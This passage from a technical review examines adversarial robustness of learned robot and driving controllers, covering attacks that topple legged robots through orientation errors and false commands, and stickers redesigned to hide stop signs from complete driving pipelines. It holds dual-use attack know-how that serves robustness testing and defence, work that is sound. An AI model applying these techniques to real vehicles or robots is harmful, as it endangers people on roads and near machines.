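Before running the arm, Fang and colleagues tested the policy on recorded images and found that it mostly didn't need help with corrupted ones. At standard severity, the corruptions shifted the predicted joint angles by an average of 0.63 degrees. Two predictions from the same clean image differ by about as much, 0.65 degrees, because the policy is partly random. Even at full severity, rain, snow, haze, noise and compression changed the error relative to the human demonstration by no more than 8%, but strong motion blur raised it by 134% and severe darkness by 117%.

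This comparison used recorded images, so the policy's mistakes could not affect what it saw next. The trials with the moving arm therefore matter more. Fang and colleagues concentrated on the harmful corruptions and counted successes in 20 attempts:

| Condition | Cube into box, unrepaired → repaired | Cup onto coaster, unrepaired → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 |
| Motion blur | 1 → 19 | 2 → 16 |
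| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 → 18 | 0 → 15 |

These effects are large, and the repair did no measurable harm to clean images. Repairing both camera images took only 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 116 milliseconds for one run of the policy. In further trials with artificial darkness, and with corruptions that kept changing, the arm succeeded in at least 8 of 10 attempts without repair, so an engineer who tested only those conditions would have concluded that the repair network was unnecessary.

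The motion blur was artificial and of the same type used to train the repair network. The room was actually dark, but the added noise was also artificial. In simulation, where Fang and colleagues also tested six families of corruption absent from the network's training, average returns were 70% to 97% of the return with clean images. Across eight simulated tasks, repair recovered 81% of the return lost to corruption, but it recovered only 10% in one of them, spinning an object with a finger.

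None of these corruptions was chosen to defeat the policy, so the study measures robustness to bad weather and poor cameras, not to an attacker. The repair network is itself a neural network that reads the corrupted image, and it has no certificate. It may also turn a badly degraded image into a clean one with a plausible but wrong cup position, in which case a detector that examines only the repaired image is less likely to raise an alarm. A cautious design would run the detector on the original image.

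## Legged robots: from simulated attacks to falls on hardware

Nearly all the attacks described so far were run in simulation, often with limits set in standard deviations of each reading. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead set their adversary's limits in degrees, newtons and metres per second. They trained the adversary in simulation to topple the four-legged robot ANYmal, then ran the attack on the physical robot.

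### Two policies for one robot

Shi and colleagues attacked two policies. The simpler one is a blind version of Rudin and colleagues' walking policy. It receives 48 numbers describing the body, the joints and the commanded velocity. It has no memory, and its training included no random pushes.

Miki and colleagues trained the strong policy for places like caves and snowy mountains, and it rarely fails in the field. It helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics contest in real underground environments. The policy takes 341 numbers as input, 208 of them terrain heights, and its recurrent network retains information from earlier readings.

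The push tests and the experiment with volunteers described below involved only the simple policy, while the attacks on the physical robot involved only the strong one.

### Three channels and their limits

Against the strong policy, the adversary could use three channels:

| Channel | Limit | Largest change per control step (0.02 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | ±0.5 m/s forwards and sideways, ±0.5 rad/s turning | 0.05 m/s, 0.05 rad/s |
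| Orientation estimate | ±3° in roll, pitch and yaw | 0.3° |
| External force on the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N |

Because its rate of change is limited, an orientation error needs a fifth of a second to grow from zero to 3°. Only this channel introduces observation errors in the sense used here. A false velocity command makes the robot do something its operator didn't intend, and a force changes the robot's true state.

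Shi and colleagues chose the limits based on experience with robots in the field. They did not perturb the joint readings because modern encoders have negligible errors. Orientation estimates are less accurate because the robot derives them from a noisy IMU and an imperfect model of its own motion.

### Why negating the walking reward failed

The adversary is a neural network, trained with PPO, that receives the same observations as the policy. In the MuJoCo experiments, the learned adversaries' reward was the negative of the robot's reward. Shi and colleagues also tried this reward, and the robot walked badly but did not fall.

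The walking reward includes penalties for poor velocity tracking, high torques and similar faults, so a stumbling robot can receive a negative reward at every step. After a fall, it receives nothing. Suppose, for example, that the attacked robot receives −0.2 per step and 500 steps remain. The adversary gains 100 if the robot keeps stumbling and 0 if it falls, so the adversary learns to keep the robot on its feet.

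Shi and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a reward of its own. With the weights they used for causing falls, it is, at each step,

−1 (while the robot has not failed) + 0.1*g* + 0.05(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5 Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/τ_lim,ⱼ − 1)

Here *g* is −1 when the robot is upright and rises as it tips over, ωₓ and ω_y are the body's roll and pitch rates, τⱼ is the torque in joint *j*, and τ_lim,ⱼ is the soft limit on that torque. The first term rewards the adversary for making the robot fall early. The others reward it for tilting, shaking and overloading the robot, which gives the adversary useful feedback long before it causes its first fall.

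Training the adversary took 240 iterations with all the reward terms. It took 720 without the torque term and 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, but both of these adversaries still caused falls. Without the first term, the attack failed, probably because an adversary is rewarded for shaking the robot only while the robot stays up.

### A penalty for jerky attacks

An adversary with no further restriction flips its perturbation back and forth between the positive and negative limits. Real estimation errors rarely behave like that, so the training objective also subtracts

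λ × ‖*W*₁‖ × ‖*W*₂‖ × … 

where *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on are the weight matrices of the adversary's layers. The norm ‖*W*‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit, which is the most that the layer can magnify a change in its inputs. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, a change of 0.01 in every input can change no output by more than 0.09.

A small product therefore forces the adversary to respond gradually as the robot moves. The resulting errors look more like those of a real estimator, but they are weaker than the worst errors possible within the same limits.

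### Random pushes and human attackers

The tests on the simple policy show that weaknesses are hard to find without a search program. In simulation, Shi and colleagues commanded the robot to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. The adversary could push its body with up to 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, along each horizontal axis.

Four standard push tests served as baselines for the learned adversary: a constant random push, random pushes that change every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes whose random direction changes every two seconds, and a single random blow lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these caused a failure in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fall every time. The 1,000 trials can therefore bound the failure rate only for pushes drawn in those four ways.

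Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot. Each learned the controls and then had five minutes to push the robot and falsify its sideways and turning commands with a joystick. Three succeeded, and their robots survived for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds under a learned adversary. To make the comparison fair, that adversary received no joint readings and could change its output only five times a second.

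The comparison still favoured the adversary, which had trained against this policy throughout. But it does show that a few minutes of pushing by an experienced engineer is a poor test. Neither experiment involves false sensor readings, so they provide evidence about search methods, not observation errors.

### What random disturbances in training miss

The simple policy's training included no random pushes, so its weakness is perhaps unsurprising. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a similar policy that also used terrain heights, applying random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A learned adversary with the same force limit still made it fall.

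Domain randomization helped the robot withstand attacks. The improvement was measured by training adversaries that were given their force limit, then lowering that limit until the robot stayed up. Toppling the robot took more force if its training had included random pushes, and more still if it had then been fine-tuned against an adversary.

A rough calculation suggests why random draws are not enough. If a fall requires seven pushes in a row, each pointing into the right quarter of all directions, random draws produce it about once in 16,000 attempts. The sequence may occasionally appear in training, but too rarely to have much effect on what the policy learns.

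An adversary finds only the weaknesses that its allowed attacks can exploit. In one experiment, the adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After the controller was fine-tuned against it, a new adversary that could push in both directions toppled the robot from the other side. In a similar test, the initial training included pushes only from roughly the front and back. The first adversary found that the robot was weak against pushes from the left, and after fine-tuning, a second adversary found the same weakness on the right. Fine-tuning against both adversaries made the robot clearly more stable on both sides.

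### Three degrees

Against the strong policy, adversaries that could use only commands, only orientation errors or only forces all failed to topple the robot within the limits. Adversaries succeeded with every combination of two of these channels, and with all three together.

Nobody can accurately reproduce the pushes a program chooses on a physical robot, so the hardware attack used only commands and orientation errors. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack made ANYmal fall both in simulation and on flat ground in the laboratory, but when the errors were limited to 2°, the robot kept its balance in both. Shi and colleagues stopped the hardware runs before the robot hit the ground to protect it, so a "fall" on hardware means that the robot had started to fall.

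This agreement is good evidence that a weakness found in simulation can exist on the real robot, but it is a demonstration without a success rate over many hardware runs. The 2° limit is also not proven safe, because Shi and colleagues scaled down the errors of an existing adversary. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might have found a different way to succeed.

Ordinary orientation errors peaked at almost 3° while ANYmal walked over a flat indoor floor. Shi and colleagues measured them by comparing the robot's state estimator with a motion-capture system, which tracks the body accurately with external cameras. They note that such errors tend to grow considerably on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot.

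*DAMP* (2026) found a similar pattern in a humanoid robot, using a policy trained together with a network that removes noise from its readings. The estimation error was largest just after the robot started walking, when its state was changing quickly. Natural errors may therefore be largest when the robot can least tolerate them, so tests with the independent noise used in many simulators may overestimate robustness.

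So the adversary's errors were realistic in size. Shi and colleagues go further and call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they did not estimate how often errors of this size occur in a harmful sequence while the velocity command also changes harmfully.

The main caveat is that orientation errors alone did not topple the robot when it ran the strong policy, so the study does not show that observation errors by themselves make this robot fall. It also does not prove that the robot is safe from them. Perhaps a false command first leads the robot into a movement with little margin, and an orientation error of three degrees is then enough to topple it.

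Shi and colleagues compared attacks on different combinations of channels but did not test attacks at different phases of a step. A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), correctly reports that combined attacks worked where single ones did not, but it also says this demonstrates vulnerabilities tied to phases of the robot's gait, which the experiment does not support.

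### Stairs, other kinds of damage and a conventional controller

On simulated stairs, an adversary with access to the terrain heights turned the robot towards an edge, then used the drop to topple it. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. The hardware tests took place on flat ground for safety reasons, so they may understate what an adversary under the same limits could do on other terrain.

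Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the adversary's reward and also found failures that don't start with a fall, which a tester who counts only falls would miss. In one, the body struck a front leg. In another, the robot landed on one foot in a posture that pushed a knee motor past its torque limit.

Replacing a learned controller with a conventional one does not automatically remove the weakness. With the same limits on commands and orientation, an adversary also succeeded against a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. The robot used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements using an explicit physical model.

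### Fine-tuning with a few adversarial episodes

Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the strong policy by continuing its training in simulation. Each robot had a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary, attacking through all three channels, instead of the usual random disturbances. A much higher chance could make the policy too cautious, because this adversary topples robots so easily.

New adversaries trained against the new policy, with orientation limits from 0.1° to 5°, did not topple the robot in simulation or on hardware, even though an operator pushed the physical robot at the same time. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance under the original policy but reacted better and was more stable under the new one.

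Ordinary performance barely changed. The average error in following the commanded speed changed by between −0.006 and +0.008 metres per second across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones. Average joint torque fell by 1.76 newton metres on rough ground and changed by less than half a newton metre elsewhere.

This loss of performance is much smaller than in the HalfCheetah experiments, where smoothness training roughly halved the natural return. Possible reasons are that the adversary appeared in only a few episodes, its limits were close to natural errors, and the policy was already robust at the start.

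Training a new adversary is the right test, and the humanoid runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained failed it. But the new adversaries here used the same kind of search as the old one. Walker2d's score depended heavily on which algorithm trained the adversary, so a tester should try at least one other algorithm before treating 5° as safe.

### Attacks at selected moments on a humanoid

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained walking and dancing policies for a 29-joint version of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They trained the policies against an adversary that had to select when to attack. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026 as *Keep On Going*, with the attacks renamed from "critical" to "selective".

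At each control step, the adversary outputs a perturbation and a switch, *b*, which is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. Its reward is

*R* − λ*b*

where *R* rewards falls, tilting, rotation and vertical movement of the body. An attack on a stable robot costs λ and gains almost nothing, so the adversary learns to wait. As in the ANYmal study, a penalty on the network's weights keeps the perturbations smooth.

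The adversary waits because constant interference during training makes the robot walk cautiously everywhere, even where it is stable. In simulation, policies trained against constant interference lost performance faster as the perturbation limits grew. They also lost more performance on undisturbed ground than policies trained with domain randomization.

A very high penalty on attacks doesn't work either. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues raised the penalty λ from 0.001 to 0.1, the dancing policy improved, but at 10 the adversary attacked so rarely that the policy learned little from it.

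The adversary learned to time its attacks in a way that makes physical sense. In one simulated run, it did not attack while the robot was on flat ground, then attacked for a few steps as the robot was about to climb stairs, and the robot fell. It attacked a larger share of steps on harder terrain, and a larger share when the robot was dancing than when it was walking. This is direct evidence that a humanoid's vulnerability to small disturbances varies greatly from moment to moment.

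The disturbances were not only observation errors. The adversary could change the readings of the body and joints, and in the walking task also the terrain heights. But it could also alter the policy's commands, the gains of the motor controllers and the joint torques. The simulated success rates were:

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
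| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Random disturbances and attacks had the same limits, so the middle row agrees with the ANYmal result. The last row is harder to interpret because the 2025 version does not describe training a new adversary against the finished policy.

### Hardware trials on the humanoid

On the physical G1, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared domain randomization with adversarial training on real terrain, in 20 trials each. The number of successful crossings was:

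| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 | 18 |
| Stairs | 9 | 17 |
| Gravel | 14 | 18 |
| Sand | 14 | 18 |
| Grass | 16 | 19 |
| Total of 100 | 64 | 90 |

The difference on grass could easily be luck. If the two policies were equally good, the second would have at most one of the five failures about 17% of the time. Over all terrains, however, the first policy failed 36 times and the second 10 times, which is hard to explain by chance. The abstract of *Keep On Going* reports a 40% improvement. In the 2025 figures, that fits both the gain of 40 percentage points on stairs and the relative increase in total successes, from 64 to 90.

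In a second test, the robot had to perform a 48-second dance. The policy trained with domain randomization gradually drifted from the planned motion and lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained policy completed the dance.

Unlike Lechner and colleagues' person-following robot, which learned by imitation, the G1 got better at its ordinary tasks after adversarial training, and the fine-tuned ANYmal performed almost as well as before. The results suggest that adversarial training can help real robots, but they do not isolate the benefit of training on false observations.

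The trials on the physical G1 included no deliberate attacks. The closest thing to an observation error came from thin ridges where two pieces of terrain met, which the robot's lidar-based height map hardly detected. The policy trained with domain randomization often tripped there and fell, while the adversarially trained policy handled them. This is useful evidence about natural gaps in a robot's perception, but it does not establish how large an error the robot can withstand.

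### Which readings matter most

In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, ANYmal and Aliengo. STAR has full access to the policy's network. It uses the network's gradient to choose the direction in which to change each reading, and a second, trained network to choose which readings to change more.

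The *fall rate* in their results is the number of falls divided by the number of control steps, so its percentages look tiny. With 100 steps a second, they convert into average walking time per fall:

| Robot | Disturbance | Forward speed | Fall rate | Walking time per fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | None | 3.97 m/s | 0.025% | 40 s |
| ANYmal | Random noise | 3.96 m/s | 0.029% | 34 s |
| ANYmal | STAR | 3.05 m/s | 0.746% | 1.3 s |
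| Aliengo | None | 3.78 m/s | 0.464% | 2.2 s |
| Aliengo | Random noise | 3.75 m/s | 0.491% | 2.0 s |
| Aliengo | STAR | 3.27 m/s | 1.420% | 0.7 s |

For ANYmal, random noise within the same budget had almost no effect, while adversarially chosen errors made falls about 30 times as frequent. The Aliengo results are less persuasive because the fall rate, taken literally, means that this robot fell about every two seconds even with perfect sensors. The attack therefore worsened a controller that already walked poorly.

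STAR trains its adversary on the negative of the walking reward, the approach that failed in the other ANYmal study. The results probably differ because of the sign of the walking reward. In STAR, the attacked ANYmal still earned an average of 0.71 per step, so the adversary lost more reward the longer the robot stayed up.

STAR concentrated its changes on the body's orientation and the readings of the front legs, whereas the best competing attack spread them more evenly. STAR's changes also recurred at regular intervals, which Zhang, Duan and colleagues cautiously link to the rhythm of the robot's steps. One could test that link by applying the same error at different points of a stride and comparing how often the robot falls.

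The importance of orientation readings supports the choice to attack them on hardware. Large errors in the leg readings are less realistic. Knowing which readings an attack relies on still helps a designer decide where to add a second sensor.

Training against STAR also protected the simulated robots from other gradient attacks. The defended ANYmal's median reward stayed above 1.0 under every attack tried, while the original policy's was 1.14 without an attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests a related attack on a simulated ANYmal on flat and hilly ground.

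### What remains untested

None of these studies toppled a physical legged robot with false observations alone.

The terrain measurements are another gap. Shi and colleagues expect these measurements to be vulnerable because there are so many of them. They left them out because their method might not be the most effective way to produce that many coordinated errors at every step. The humanoid adversary did alter the height map, but only in simulation and only by scaling and shifting the values.

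Push tests remain a common measure of robustness. *ADP* (2026), for example, evaluates a simulated humanoid with sudden velocity changes of up to 4.5 metres per second and shows the real robot recovering from repeated pushes. A robot that handles pushes equally well might do much worse if its tilt estimate were off by 3°, and testing this would need only a small software change.

It is also unclear how an attacker could cause the ANYmal falls. The adversary received all the policy's observations 50 times a second and could rewrite the orientation estimate and the velocity command. Anyone with that much access to the robot's computer could probably cut power to the motors instead. The experiment is therefore more relevant to unlucky combinations of natural errors and commands than to sabotage.

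Frey and colleagues describe verifying and certifying the safety of legged robots' controllers as an open problem. One difficulty is defining which states are safe when the robot can observe only part of its situation. Engineers could more easily measure how often a robot's real orientation errors end in a fall. They could record the errors with motion capture on slippery and uneven ground, then replay them in simulation at different moments and with different commands.

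## Cars: camera attacks, driving simulators and commercial systems

An error in a single camera image seldom crashes a car. At 30 miles per hour and 20 images a second, a car moves 67 centimetres between images, and the next image usually gives the software a chance to correct its mistake. How long an error must last to cause harm depends largely on how the driving software is designed.

### From the image to the steering and brakes

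In a modular system, the perception layer usually consists of a detector, which marks the objects in each image, and a tracker, which combines the marks from successive images into a list of objects. The planner and controller rely on this list.

Trackers filter out most short detection errors. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several trackers. The tracker in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, adds an object after the detector has found it in 4 images in a row, and removes it only after 6 misses in a row. This greatly weakens an attack that works in only some images, but has much less effect on one that works in nearly all of them. If a sticker makes the detector miss a stop sign in 60% of images, independently each time, the chance that the next six images are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about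 5%. If the sticker works in 95% of images, the chance is 74%.

Independent misses are easier to handle than correlated ones. If the sun shines into the lens for a second, the detector may miss the sign 20 times in a row, and the tracker drops it after the sixth. Even then, the loss matters only if the sign is missing when the car reaches the last point at which it can brake in time, because the car will then run it. At town speeds, a sign lost at 80 metres and detected again at 50 does no harm.

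An end-to-end policy uses one network to turn the image into a steering command, with no list of objects in between. An error therefore reaches the wheels in the same control cycle, and only the car's inertia and the following images reduce its effect. Suppose a false image makes a car travelling at 30 miles per hour turn left at 0.2 radians per second. If the error lasts for one image, the heading changes by about half a degree, and a second later the car is 13 centimetres too far left. If the error lasts for the whole second, the car is 1.3 metres too far left, which is enough to leave most lanes.

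### End-to-end policies under attack

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an end-to-end driving policy in the simulator TORCS. Without an attack, the policy's return over the first 500 images was 571. The return fell to 6 when they used the network's weights to compute a new perturbation for every image, changing each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. Random noise within the same limit did no harm.

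Pan and colleagues also computed a single pattern from the first ten images of a drive and added that same pattern to every later image. The return was 9, so the single pattern lowered it almost as much as hundreds of separately computed ones.

All of this took place in a simulator, where the attacker could edit pixels directly. Pan and colleagues then printed a pattern and placed it in front of an Anki Vector, a small toy robot that drives around a closed playground. Its policy uses camera images to choose whether to go forward, turn left or turn right. They believed this was the first attack on a physical robot trained by reinforcement learning.

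The attack was tested from 50 viewing angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. With the pattern directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded in 55% of cases when it was designed using the network's weights, and in 50% when it was designed only by querying the policy. With the pattern mounted off-centre, the success rates were between 29% and 48%.

This shows that a printed object can change a robot's decisions, but the test counts individual decisions, and a robot that makes one bad turn may recover at the next image. The results also don't include a harmless picture of the same size for comparison. An unfamiliar poster might disrupt such a simple policy even without an adversarial pattern, as unfamiliar opponents did in Gleave and colleagues' penalty shoot-out.

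### An attacker who has only recordings

Even with Pan and colleagues' faster method, designing an attack by querying the policy takes 1,000 to 6,000 queries per image. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* tests an attacker who makes no queries. This attacker builds a substitute for the policy from 20 recorded episodes of safe driving and from practice in a simulator of the same task.

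The attacker needs much more during the attack, because it must read the true observation and replace it with a false one at every control step. An intruder in the vehicle's software could do this, but someone beside the road could not.

One test used a map in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and a policy that had learned to stay below 10 kilometres per hour. Without an attack, the policy exceeded that limit on an average of 0.01 steps per episode. With the attack, the average was between 7.7 and 11.9 steps, depending on the attack budget. The return barely changed, falling from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 at the largest budget.

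An episode can last up to 1,001 steps, so a dozen violations is not many. The cost does not measure how far the car exceeded the limit, and it excludes collisions and driving off the road. The result is therefore evidence that the attack can make the car exceed the limit, but not that it can cause a crash.

At all three budgets, the attack did more damage than attacks with access to the policy's predictions of cost and reward. This may be due more to weaknesses in the competing attacks than to the strength of this one. The complete controller included a speed filter after the policy, and the attacks that used the policy's gradients did not account for that filter.

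An attacker can use recordings of a different policy for the same task, which worked about as well as recordings of the target on four simulated car and drone tasks. The attack was unreliable with either kind. It beat random noise in 25 of 33 comparisons when it used another policy's recordings, and in 19 of 33 when it used the target's own.

The paper also compares defences on three of these tasks, though not in MetaDrive. The table gives the average number of violations in episodes of up to 300 steps:

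| Training of the attacked policy | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Against maximum-cost attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With a smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| With a smoothness penalty aimed at maximum-cost attacks | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Smoothness penalties helped on every task, while adversarial training gave little protection. In the car task, adversarial training and noise training cut violations under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but there were still more than 60 under the attack, so a test with random noise would have been misleading.

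The attack in the last column did less damage to the undefended drone than random noise did. The value of 65.6 therefore understates how fragile that drone was, and adversarial training may not have made it worse. In the same task, a smoothness penalty also cut the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553, and a third variant of the penalty left the drone with almost no return.

More cautious driving also helped. In a task where a simulated car has to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit, some policies trained with a different method drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less return. They committed no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had their weights. At 0.20, they committed 29 to 68 violations per episode, compared with 257 for the usual policy.

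### The trial on a robot car

The same study attacked a ROSMASTER R2, a small robot car, on an indoor track. A fixed network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers. The policy uses these numbers, along with the measured speed and turning rate, to set the throttle and steering.

The attacker altered these 130 numbers directly, not the scene in front of the camera. Perhaps no poster or light could make the compression network produce the same false numbers, so the trial represents an attacker who has broken into the robot's software.

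Each run lasted 300 control steps unless the car left the track. The "violation rate" in the table is the share of steps in which the car drove or turned too fast, and it also counts every step the car missed after leaving the track.

| Disturbance (budget 0.1) | Left the track | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Maximal action difference, recordings only | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
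| Demonstration-guided, recordings only | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Demonstration-guided, with the policy's weights | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

The jump from 9.0% to 65.2% mainly reflects the attack steering the car off the track. Half of the runs under the demonstration-guided attack ended within about 93 steps, and a run that ends at step 93 scores at least 69% for the missing steps alone, even if the car never drove too fast. The baseline also partly reflects where the turning-rate limit was set, since the undisturbed car exceeded that limit in 5% of steps.

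How often the car left the track is therefore the better measure, and the difference between 0 of 20 and 17 of 19 is far too large to be due to chance. The experimenters did not alternate attacked and normal runs, so a weak battery or a change in the light could have influenced some comparisons. But they ended every session with a normal run, and the car stayed on the track each time.

### Hiding a stop sign from a complete driving system

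Many researchers have designed stickers that hide a stop sign from a detector. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether the best of these would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from the driver's side of the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance.

Next, they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted detections at the measured rates. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It approached the sign ten times at each speed: 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

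None of the five sticker-detector combinations caused a violation, even though the most successful sticker had hidden its sign in 71% of cases. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its braking point. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90% of images at distances of 15 to 20 metres. If the misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is less than one in a million.

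The 71% figure is itself misleading because it is an average over all distances, and that detector never found even an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the sign with the sticker slightly more often than the one without. Much of the attack's apparent success was therefore due to the detector's short range.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the stickers to work at the distances that matter for braking. The share of runs in which the car failed to stop changed as follows:

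| Detector | Speed | Older sticker | Redesigned sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

So the tracker protected the car only from attacks designed without accounting for it. The redesigned stickers were less effective at low speed, because a slower car can brake closer to the sign, where stickers work less well.

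The older stickers' complete failure also depends on hard braking. The tests let the car brake at about 6 m/s², which Wang, Luo and colleagues treat as its maximum. At 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 miles per hour needs 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to register the sign much earlier. With this gentler braking, one of the older stickers caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system.

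For pedestrians, a T-shirt pattern from earlier work, added digitally to real video, already led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned pattern raised this to 82%. But the comparison did not include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so weak detectors may again have caused some of these collisions.

The simulation deleted detections in each image independently. A real sticker probably causes misses in several consecutive images from one angle and then stops working from another. Long runs of misses would then be more common than in the simulation, and the true violation rates could be higher for both old and new stickers.

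### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described its attack as the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's recognition system in normal driving. Such demonstrations usually involved only one car, so they did not show how many others had the same weakness.

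Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test so far in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four cars of model years 2023 and 2024 from popular brands in the United States. Outsiders can't access the cars' networks, so they designed stickers against two public detectors and checked whether the stickers also worked on the cars. They used three published attack methods, which had succeeded in 52% of cases on average when their inventors transferred them between academic detectors.

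Wang, Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign. Two of the cars display stop signs and three display speed limits, which makes 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. The researchers tried each combination three times. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two.

| Car and sign | Keeps a sign in memory for 60 seconds | Successful combinations |
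|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Wang, Xie and colleagues unexpectedly found that three of the four cars behaved as if a sign were still there after it had been removed (see the column on memory). They displayed the sign in front of a stationary car for as little as one second, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars had stored the sign's location and deleted it only after passing that location, whereas an ordinary tracker deletes an object within about three seconds of its disappearance.

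This makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car and easier to make the car detect a fake one. The approach can be divided into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If an attack works in each stretch with independent probability *x*, it hides a real sign with probability *xᵐ*, because it has to work in every stretch. It makes the car store a fake sign with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*, because it only has to work once. For *x* = 0.5 and five stretches, these probabilities are 3% and 97%.

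When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to stickers they had measured on public detectors, the average success of transferred hiding attacks fell from 39% to 13%. For one method that can also create fake signs, they estimated a success rate of 64% on detectors it was not designed for. These formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 metres probably has a better than average chance of working at 15, so the true gap between hiding signs and creating fake ones is likely smaller.

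They suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed on commercial cars, but their results fit this poorly. Car 2 was the only car on which an attack worked, even though it has this memory, and car 1 resisted every attack without it. A simpler explanation is that most of the stickers did not fool the cars' detectors in the first place.

The cars drove at 5 miles per hour for safety. Starting from 50 metres away, a car has about 22 seconds to detect the sign at that speed, compared with 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour. Hiding a sign is therefore harder in this test than on a normal road, and some of the 28 failed attacks might succeed at higher speed. Attacks could also work better if they were designed with the car's own network, or if the stickers targeted the distances that matter for braking.

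Still, these are the best available data on production cars. Most published attacks did not transfer to them, which contradicts the impression that a printed pattern is enough to make a modern car miss a traffic sign. However, on one popular car, two of the six stop-sign attacks worked in all three attempts. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer and agreed not to name the model, so buyers cannot tell which car it is.

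The test covers only what the cars display. No run required a car to brake for a sign by itself, and a human driver could still recognize the signs.

### Glare, dust and dirt

Poor visibility can blind a camera without any attack. In 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) detects reduced visibility and responds appropriately. FSD is a driver-assistance system that uses cameras and requires human supervision. The investigation followed four reported crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

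In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall. NHTSA (2026) is examining FSD's "degradation detection", which should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

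Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that NHTSA's analysis of Tesla's FSD in low visibility covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Tesla changed the detection system after a pedestrian's death, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes. In several crashes that the agency found in Tesla's records, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

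A tracker cannot average out this kind of error. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 40 metres during three seconds of glare, while a tracker that tolerates five missed images at 20 images a second can cover a gap of only a quarter of a second. The degradation detector is a runtime safeguard, but it has to detect camera problems using images from those same cameras.

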